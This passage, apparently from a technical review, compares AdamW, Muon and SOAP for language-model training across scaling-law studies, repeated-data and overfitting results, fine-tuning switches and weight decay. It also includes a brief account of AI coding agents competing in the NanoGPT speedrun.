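| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | About 20 | 1.92 (computation) |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million | 20 to 160 | Up to 1.4 (tokens) |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | About 1.1 (tokens) |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Near compute-optimal | About 1.4 (computation) |
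| Volkova and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | 30 to 200 | 1.41 or 2.08 (tokens) |
| Hägele and colleagues | 270 to 810 million active | About 55 | 1.55 (computation) |

### How well AdamW was tuned

An optimizer no better than AdamW can appear up to twice as fast if the AdamW baseline is poorly tuned. Many papers on new optimizers trained their AdamW baseline with the settings published for GPT-3, which include a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. When Wen and colleagues tuned only that learning rate on a 100-million-parameter model, AdamW became up to twice as fast. The best learning rate for one of their small models was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

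Comparing optimizers at the same settings can also be unfair, because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (another matrix-based optimizer) and 0.6 for Lion (a sign-based one). On a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise.

Wen and colleagues criticize Liu and colleagues for using the same settings for different optimizers and for comparing models before the end of training. Loss curves can cross more than once as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss midway through a run may not have the lower loss at the end.

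Poor tuning probably doesn't explain all the difference. Volkova and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every optimizer at every model size and still found a multiplier of 2.08 on the OLMo models. However, they chose the other settings on a 50-million-parameter model and reused them. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning as models and datasets grew, while AdamW also needed changes to its warmup, weight decay and batch size. Retuning only the learning rate may therefore have put AdamW at a disadvantage in the larger models.

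### Choosing settings for larger models

Qiu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune. They scaled each optimizer's learning rate according to muP and set weight decay proportional to 1/width. With these rules, the gain stayed near 1.4 as the models grew, but it quickly disappeared when they left the settings unscaled.

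Under muP alone, the best learning rate for some optimizers still changed with model width. Qiu and colleagues reduced this change by dividing large matrices into blocks before preconditioning them and by fixing the largest singular value of each update.

For their 1.2-billion-parameter models, Wen and colleagues instead fitted a formula to the best settings of the smaller models and extrapolated it. They checked the formula at this size only for AdamW, where a full search showed that the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the formula was less accurate for Muon or SOAP, the comparison would have understated their gains.

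A small error would be enough. In the Chinchilla formula, an optimizer with data multiplier M lowers the loss by:

ΔL = (B/D^β)(1 − M^(−β))

The longest 1.2-billion-parameter runs used 193 billion tokens, for which the original constants give a data term of 0.284 nats. A multiplier of 1.4 lowers the loss by 0.026 nats and one of 1.1 by 0.008. If slightly wrong settings raised Muon's loss by 0.018 nats, a true multiplier of 1.4 would be measured as 1.1. Wen and colleagues counted any settings within 0.0064 of the best loss as approximately optimal, and a difference that large is equivalent to changing the number of tokens by about 8 percent.

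Qiu and colleagues make the same point about computation. When loss falls with computation C as C^(−0.05), a 2 percent change in loss changes the estimated computation by about 40 percent.

The same exponent gives a rough reading of another set of runs. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists these validation losses:

| Optimizer | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
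|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 |

These losses imply that Muon reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 and SOAP by 1.5, with no clear decline in the savings between 350 and 760 million parameters. The conversion is crude, but the estimates fit a steady gain better than a disappearing one.

Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs also gave Muon a multiplier of roughly 2 at about 20 tokens per parameter. A decline to 1.1 at this size is therefore not a general result, though it could still hold for the recipe that Wen and colleagues used.

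### Batch size and tokens per parameter

Batch size can change which optimizer wins. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that Mars and AdEMAMix, another variant of AdamW, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite and think batch size explains most of the conflict. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly on 130-million-parameter models with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out gradient noise, which helps more with small batches.

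Wen and colleagues also found that, for each model size, the multipliers of Muon, SOAP and Kron rose with the amount of training text. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. At 320 tokens per parameter, SOAP beat Muon on models with 130 and 300 million parameters, and NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, also beat Muon on the smaller model.

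Volkova and colleagues' estimates fit this pattern. SOAP had a higher ρ_D than Muon in both model families they trained, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues suggest that SOAP benefits in long runs from its record of past gradient sizes, which Muon doesn't keep. Many released models are trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, so Muon may not be the most token-efficient choice for them, though the evidence for SOAP's advantage in long runs comes from small models.

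The text and the architecture also affect the result. Volkova and colleagues used the same batch size and training schedule for the OLMo and Llama models, yet Muon's ρ_D was 2.08 for one family and 1.41 for the other. The OLMo models trained on ClimbMix and the Llama models on FineWeb, and the architectures differed in normalization, attention and activation functions. Because the text and the architecture changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

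### Tokens, computation and time

A compute multiplier differs from a data multiplier because AdamW could use extra computation to train a larger model as well as to process more text. Near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the two multipliers are almost equal, because a small percentage increase in parameters lowers the loss as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. Under the Chinchilla constants, 1.92 times the computation, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss about as much as 1.98 times the tokens at a fixed model size. Far from that ratio, the two multipliers can differ more.

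Token savings can also shrink when measured in training time. In Volkova and colleagues' time fit, Muon kept an advantage only in the size term, while SOAP had the highest time factor, 1.44. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, by contrast, a SOAP step took 2.3 times as long as an AdamW step at 760 million parameters, and SOAP's stored values took 4.5 times as much memory. A Muon step took only 15 percent longer. At these speeds, SOAP's estimated 1.5-fold token saving would not make up for its slower steps, but Muon's 1.3-fold saving would.

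The new optimizer in that paper, FOAM, is a version of SOAP that needs less compute. At 760 million parameters, it reached a loss of 2.796, compared with 2.791 for SOAP, and its steps took only 17 percent longer than AdamW's. SOAP's token savings therefore don't necessarily require slow steps.

NAdamW, which uses a different form of momentum, was also about 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW in Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs. Neither Muon nor SOAP had a significant advantage when NAdamW was the baseline.

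### Comparisons above two billion parameters

Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 AdamW and Muon runs. The laws predict that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have a slightly higher loss with Muon than with AdamW. The few comparisons on larger models don't support such a reversal.

lucaslingle's blog post *AdamW or Muon?* compares AdamW and Muon on a 4.7-billion-parameter model at equal running time. Both used batches of about 2.1 million tokens and the best of five learning rates. AdamW trained for 50,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. Muon's steps took longer, so it completed only 43,000, or 90 billion tokens. Muon's final loss was 2.237, compared with 2.243 for AdamW.

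The 0.006 difference in loss could be noise, but Muon also used 14 percent fewer tokens. If the losses were equal, the data multiplier would be 1.16. If the difference is real, the multiplier is about 1.24, using the Chinchilla constants. Muon's steps were about 16 percent slower, but its extra matrix operations should slow them by only about 1 percent at this batch size, so a better implementation might have increased its lead.

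In the largest comparison, from NVIDIA, Khona and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5×10^22 FLOP, about a twelfth of the computation used for Chinchilla. They matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's and used the same learning rate instead of tuning Muon separately, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Muon.

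On the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower training loss and fewer loss spikes than AdamW at the same batch size of 25 million tokens. The table shows benchmark scores in percent.

| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 25M batch | 30B, Muon, 50M batch | 72B, AdamW, 25M batch | 72B, Muon, 50M batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
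| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Math average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

At equal batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every row. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon led in four rows and trailed by 3 points in math. Each column comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

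A stabilized version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon when training another 30-billion-parameter model with batches of up to about 100 million tokens. A version of Muon with exact orthogonalization also did slightly better than ordinary Muon.

These runs show that Muon and SOAP can outperform AdamW over trillions of tokens. But Khona and colleagues give no data multiplier, and calculating one would require AdamW runs of several lengths. We therefore don't know whether the multiplier at this scale is closer to 1.1 or 2.

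### Does the optimizer change the exponent?

Muon's proportional saving would grow with the amount of text if Muon raised the exponent β, but not if it only lowered the constant B. The theory of uneven learning and Ramani and Jain's random-feature experiments suggest that preconditioning can raise exponents. So far, language-model results show little sign of this.

Hägele and colleagues fitted loss ∝ C^(−α) to the best runs at each level of compute C and found α of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and MuonMD. The better optimizers lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. The fit assumes that loss can fall to zero, because the runs covered too narrow a range to estimate its floor. The steady 1.4-fold gain in Qiu and colleagues' runs also suggests that the benefit stays a constant factor as scale increases.

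*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. It studies a model that learns to imitate a "teacher", and splits the model's loss into a part that depends on the length of the weights and falls with exponent α_r, and a part that depends on their direction and falls with exponent α_t. Across seven optimizers, including Muon, faster progress on one part came with slower progress on the other, with 2α_r + α_t ≈ 1. When the learning rate is optimal for each amount of data D, this tradeoff makes the loss fall as D^(−1/3) for every optimizer.

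*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) did find that Muon's loss fell with a steeper exponent than stochastic gradient descent's as the amount of training text grew. The experiment used language models with about 100 million parameters, up to 10 billion tokens, and the best of seven learning rates for each amount of text. However, it didn't include AdamW, which already corrects some of the imbalance that slows gradient descent.

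### Why separate fits cannot settle the question

The obvious test is to fit a scaling law to each optimizer and compare the exponents. Volkova and colleagues' separate fits show why this fails:

| Optimizer | Data exponent β | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| SOAP | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

Taken literally, the fits imply that AdamW learns faster from additional text than Muon does but approaches a floor 0.21 nats higher. The true floor is the same for both, so the difference in fitted floors is an artifact. The difference in exponents probably is too, because a higher floor and a steeper exponent can produce almost the same curve as a lower floor and a shallower exponent.

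For example, one loss curve might have β = 0.28 and a data term of 0.65 nats at 10 billion tokens, while another has β = 0.38 and a floor 0.12 nats higher. The two curves can match at both 10 and 100 billion tokens. Between those points they differ by at most 0.009 nats, about the uncertainty on many measured losses, but at 10 trillion tokens they differ by 0.065 nats.

The choice of training runs can make this worse. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyze what happens when every run uses the same ratio k of tokens to parameters. Since D = kN, the loss becomes:

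L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^β

If α and β are close, the last two terms shrink at similar rates as the model grows, so the runs determine their sum but not how much each contributes. Using several ratios helps only if they are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters and found that more varied combinations of N and D gave better predictions in 97.3 percent of comparisons.

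They also derived a test for published experiments. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, pass it, but Volkova and colleagues' experiments, with four ratios from 30 to 200, fail. A fit that fails may still be useful, but its division between the size and data terms is usually uncertain.

This uncertainty also affects the shared law, because its constants come from AdamW runs at the same four ratios. The uncertainty may explain why Muon's advantage appears in ρ_D when the fit uses tokens and in ρ_N when it uses time. The shared law can't settle the question, because it assumes equal exponents. A direct test would be to train one model size on amounts of text that differ by at least a factor of 100, retuning both optimizers for each amount.

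### How much a better update could still gain

Muon and SOAP use only a rough approximation of the loss's curvature. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much a far more exact method could achieve. The Gauss–Newton method takes account of how all the weights interact, but ignores the curvature of the model's own outputs. For a model with 150 million parameters, the full matrix would have more than 10^16 entries, so they avoided building it:

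- Replace the model with a linear approximation around its current weights, and the loss with a quadratic one.
- Use many small steps of Muon to minimize this simpler loss.
- Search along the resulting direction for the best step length, and update the real model once.

All methods started from a model that AdamW had trained on 5 percent of the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. With very large batches, full Gauss–Newton took 54 steps to reach a loss of 3.25, while SOAP took 292, or 5.4 times as many. A version of Gauss–Newton that treated each layer separately took 78. Most of the possible gain therefore doesn't require information about how layers interact, which practical optimizers also ignore.

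The factor of 5.4 refers to steps, not tokens, and each method used a batch well beyond its critical size. Gauss–Newton also used Muon on small batches to solve the simplified problem, and Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with the same small batches as an upper limit on Gauss–Newton's performance. The experiment therefore shows that a better update could make much larger batches usable without wasting as many tokens, but it doesn't show a fivefold saving in text. The method requires too much computation for routine training.

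### The NanoGPT speedrun and its AI agents

Keller Jordan, one of Muon's developers, runs the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. The first tracks rewarded short training times. A newer track fixes the model and data and lets competitors change only the optimizer, its settings, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. The winner reaches a target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Entries must also pass a statistical test to guard against lucky random seeds.

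*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a two-week trial of two coding agents on this track. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together they made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. On May 14, 2026, Claude held the record at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,950 for GPT-5.5 and 2,990 for the best human entry.

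At a fixed batch size, going from 2,990 to 2,930 steps is a data multiplier of only 1.02. Relative to the agents' initial target of beating 3,500 steps, the 2,930-step record is a multiplier of 1.19. Most entries already start from Muon, so these gains come on top of its advantage over AdamW. The winning recipe combined Contra-Muon, a Muon variant, with SOAP for some matrices, and adjusted many settings.

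The agents were good at tuning and combining existing methods but needed human ideas to keep improving. In one phase, Prime Intellect allowed them to test only new ideas, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude found Contra-Muon in a public submission after its human supervisors restarted it. The supervisors intervened about 100 times in total, partly because Claude kept stopping to ask for instructions.

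Some of the agents' mistakes resembled those in published optimizer comparisons. The agents often tested a new optimizer without retuning its learning rate, and may therefore have dropped Shampoo and SOAP too early in the first phase. GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had fallen to its final value. Both agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Claude removed parts of its final recipe one at a time and retuned the rest, it saved about 20 more steps.

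The competition makes optimizers easy to compare because every entry trains the same model to the same loss. But a recipe tuned over thousands of runs on one small model may be closely fitted to that model. Prime Intellect did not test the winning recipe on a larger one.

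## Repeated text, overfitting and the limits of faster fitting

A better optimizer lowers the training loss sooner. When the model sees each training token only once, a lower training loss also means better predictions on unseen text. When the text repeats, the model can also lower its training loss by memorizing, so fitting the data faster may not improve those predictions.

### Fitting and generalizing

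During the first pass over the training data, a model's loss on each batch, measured before the update, is a fair test on unseen text because the weights don't yet depend on that batch. On later passes they do, so the loss reflects both what the model has learned about language and what it has memorized from that batch. Researchers therefore judge runs that repeat data by held-out loss, which is measured on text the model never trains on. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting.

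Given 100 million tokens, a perfect optimizer would immediately find the weights with the lowest possible training loss. A large enough model can bring that loss close to zero by storing the text. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so a table of which token followed each passage would predict the training text almost perfectly.

The table has no entry for a new sentence. If the model then guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, its loss would be ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A second model could contain the same table and also predict new English sentences very well. Both models have the same training loss, so minimizing that loss gives no reason to prefer the second.

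Even small models have room for such a table in principle. Kim and colleagues' models reached a loss of about 3.5 nats per token on held-out text. At that loss, 100 million tokens contain roughly 60 megabytes of information that the model can't predict. The weights of a 300-million-parameter model take up 600 megabytes at two bytes each.

Real training runs show the same split between fitting and generalizing. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) compared models that processed the same number of tokens but had different amounts of distinct text. The models with less distinct text, and therefore more epochs, had lower training losses and higher held-out losses.

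### The repetition law

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking values gives approximately this formula for the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The fit gave R* = 15.39, so each repetition is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one. For 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

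| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 billion | Approaches 0 |

The first few repetitions are nearly as good as new text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its held-out loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. For models with 2.8 billion parameters that each processed 55 billion tokens in total, the average score over 19 tasks was 20.9 with one epoch, 20.6 with four, 19.2 with 14 and 14.1 with 44, on a scale where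 random guessing scores 0.

The value of R* is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The full law also discounts parameters beyond the best number for the available text. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only repeated tokens, R* was 2.9. With that value, four epochs would be worth 287 billion fresh tokens, and the ceiling would be 392 billion. That version fitted somewhat worse, explaining 74 percent of the variation compared with 78 percent for the full law.

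The law's other constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that these constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Refitted constants explained 99 percent, and with them the discount for extra parameters almost vanished.

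### When more epochs raise the loss

Training for too many epochs can make a model worse, whereas under the repetition law extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model with AdamW on 200 million tokens, and its held-out loss first fell with more epochs and then rose. Under the same standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each.

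Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such increases too, but they removed most of the affected runs before fitting their law because its form lets loss level off but not rise. They argued that predicting the size of the increase has little practical use, since a developer can avoid it by stopping earlier or using a smaller model. They also suspected that better regularization would prevent it, and later results with strong weight decay largely support this. Some of the excluded runs were irregular, with loss on 100 million tokens rising by the time training reached 200 epochs and then falling again with further training.

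Leaving out the harm does affect practical advice, because a developer needs to know when to stop. Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per distinct token. They fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, and then tested a more flexible version of it. Given 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, they trained the model that each law recommended:

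| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

With the same compute, a larger model trained for fewer epochs was clearly better. This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to increase epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that advice to the poorly fitting constants.

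### How many epochs are useful

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition without relying on a fitted law. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters, using Muon without weight decay. For each run on repeated data, they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss in one pass. If two epochs on 1 billion tokens match a single pass over 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

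A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, in line with the 2023 law. After that, the value fell much faster than the law predicts. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones at about five epochs when the model processed 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs when it processed 300. The 2023 law predicts about 25 epochs. The lack of weight decay probably explains part of the difference.

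Muon didn't prevent overfitting in these runs. The repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text in about a quarter of the cases Chai and Xiong could compare.

They found that the cost of repetition, compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens, depends mainly on one quantity:

z = (R − 1)N/U

Here R is the number of epochs, and N includes the embeddings. The extra loss is about 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 5 billion distinct tokens, four epochs give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of 0.012 bits per byte, while sixteen epochs give z = 3 and 0.066 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, these losses are about 0.03 and 0.18 nats per token.

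Because z grows with N, a larger model overfits sooner on the same text. In separate runs on 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct web text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who trains larger models on the same text should therefore expect to repeat it fewer times, at least without stronger regularization.

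Overfitting from repetition also depends on the kind of text. A 59-million-parameter model trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens of code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while the same model trained on books showed no increase. Code is more predictable, so the model has less left to learn from it after the first few passes.

Part of the harm from repeating text seems to come from memorizing exact sequences of tokens. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how the tokenizer split words, so that repeated text looked slightly different each time. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 epochs but raised it by 0.021 after one.

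A common sign of memorization is that a model predicts its training text better than new text, but a model can get worse on new text even as this gap shrinks. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the gap nearly disappeared while the loss on held-out text rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

### Simplicity bias

Few comparisons of optimizers use repeated text. In a public competition based on 100 million tokens, the organizers found that Muon still beat AdamW and SOAP over multiple epochs, so its advantage isn't limited to single passes. But many different sets of weights can fit the same text, and the optimizer partly determines which set a model ends up with.

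In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that Muon gains speed by giving up gradient descent's useful simplicity bias, which is its tendency to learn a simple solution first and add complexity step by step. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns features one at a time, and a feature of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon, with exact orthogonalization and no momentum, learns all features at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to √s. If two features have strengths of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent takes 100 times longer to learn the weak one than the strong one, while the simplified Muon learns the weak one ten times sooner.

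The same evening-out of directions that saves tokens in a single pass becomes a drawback if the weak features are accidents of the training set. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position gave away the answer. A network could learn to identify the digit from its shape or just from the pixel.

Gradient descent relied on the shape for longer than Muon did, and its peak accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher. When the pixel and the digit indicated different answers, the final gradient-descent model followed the digit more often and the Muon model followed the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, gradient descent learned it first and Muon did better.

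Another test used two-layer transformers that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. For example, a step of 2 starting from 1 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. The training sequences had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used −2. The model trained with gradient descent continued sequences with the unseen step almost as well as sequences with a step of 2. The model trained with Muon did poorly on the unseen step, although it had learned the steps in its training data. It had apparently learned each step separately, without learning the rule they share.

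These experiments are too small and artificial to show how Muon affects a language model. They also compare Muon mainly with plain gradient descent, which nobody yet knows how to use reliably for large language models. The realistic alternative to Muon is AdamW, and in the pixel test Adam also did worse than gradient descent.

### Evidence from language models

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 Small on web text with Muon and with AdamW. They measured the weights' stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It averaged 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW, so Muon had spread the weights over more directions. More of the AdamW model's internal signals were close to zero.

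Their losses give no sign that the Muon model generalized worse:

| Held-out text | AdamW | Muon | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematics | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

Muon's lead was about seven to nine times larger on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind used in training. If the Muon model had mostly memorized its training text, its lead should have been smaller on unfamiliar text. However, the comparison covers only one small model size.

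But when they used the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning, Muon lost its advantage after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics. An experiment with a synthetic language suggested that this happens because Muon tends to memorize examples, which may make it harder to learn a pattern from a small dataset. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so the fine-tuning result fits the concern about repeated text better than the single-pass results do.

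A cleaner test would compare models with equal pretraining loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Nexus*, comparing AdamW with their own method on models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Nexus takes several small steps on different sources of text, such as code and mathematics, and passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favors weights that are close to each source's best solution over a compromise that is far from all of them.

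At 3 billion parameters, the two models had nearly the same pretraining loss. The Nexus model's loss on other kinds of text was 0.012 lower, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 15 percent higher. The update rule can therefore affect what a model learns in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. The experiment doesn't show whether Muon or AdamW reaches the better solution at equal loss.

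### Switching optimizers between training stages

If optimizers lead to different solutions, changing the optimizer after pretraining could cause problems. This matters because many open models were pretrained with AdamW, and some developers would now prefer Muon for later stages.

Early results suggested that the optimizers used for pretraining and fine-tuning should match. *ProLand* (2026) recounts that Moonshot's researchers fine-tuned versions of Moonlight pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon-pretrained version did better on all four reported benchmarks when they also fine-tuned it with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) tested both directions with two 561-million-parameter models that had similar benchmark scores. Each did better on a small set of Wikipedia articles when fine-tuned with its pretraining optimizer. The gap shrank with LoRA, a method that leaves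 the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

Liu, Wang and Zhang found that fine-tuning a model with the same optimizer used to pretrain it also reduces forgetting. They tried a range of learning rates and compared how much a model learned about a new task with how much worse it became on its pretraining text. For GPT-2 Small, the pretraining optimizer gave the best tradeoff, whether that was AdamW or Muon. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had been pretrained with AdamW, AdamW caused less forgetting than Muon for the same gain in mathematics.

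Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed test and found little lasting harm from changing the optimizer mixture between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models with seven different mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, then fine-tuned each model with the same seven mixtures. At about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, using the same mixture in both stages gave no consistent benefit on benchmarks. When they continued pretraining on the original kind of text instead of fine-tuning, matching the mixtures seemed to help at a fixed learning rate, but the benefit disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination. Matching reduced forgetting but did not improve the final scores.

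They also fine-tuned models pretrained on eight times as much text. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, in percent:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

With the longer pretraining, switching from AdamW to Muon for fine-tuning no longer improved scores, but it didn't lower them either. A Muon-pretrained model scored 2.9 points higher when it was also fine-tuned with Muon. The benefit of using the same optimizer for both stages may therefore grow with the length of pretraining, although two lengths are too few to establish a trend. On six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon gave the higher average score for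 five, mostly by small margins.

In reinforcement learning, where a model practices problems and learns from its successes, the choice of optimizer made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues trained their two longer-pretrained models on mathematics this way. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the AdamW-pretrained model reached 7.6 percent with AdamW and 8.0 percent with Muon, while the Muon-pretrained model reached 11.3 percent with either optimizer, keeping its advantage from pretraining.

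## Regularization, ensembles and distillation on a fixed text

When text was limited but computation was not, Kim and colleagues combined repetition of the text with much stronger weight decay and with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. They estimate that models trained this way can learn as much from 200 million tokens of web text as models trained the usual way would from a billion. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble kept most of the gain.

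### Stronger weight decay

Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, the value used for GPT-3. Kim and colleagues tested whether 0.1 is enough when training repeats the same text many times. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters with AdamW and searched for the best learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay at each size. Like Wen and colleagues, they changed one setting at a time until no single change lowered the held-out loss.

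| | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best number of epochs at weight decay 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The two largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss, whereas at a weight decay of 0.1 the largest model did worse than the next largest. When Kim and colleagues reused the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 for the larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size, so the settings need to be tuned separately for each model size.

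Such strong decay may help because the model loses most of what it memorized from a passage before it sees the passage again, while patterns that occur in many passages keep being reinforced. AdamW multiplies each update's contribution to the weights by 1 − ηλ at every later step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so about 37 percent of the contribution remains after 1/(ηλ) steps. For the 300-million-parameter model, that is 208 steps at the peak learning rate, while one pass over the text takes 800. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the same reduction would take 10,000 steps, longer than the whole eight-epoch run.

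The learning rate falls toward zero at the end of training, so this forgetting stops. That fits the loss curves, in which runs with strong weight decay improved slowly at first and then overtook the others near the end.

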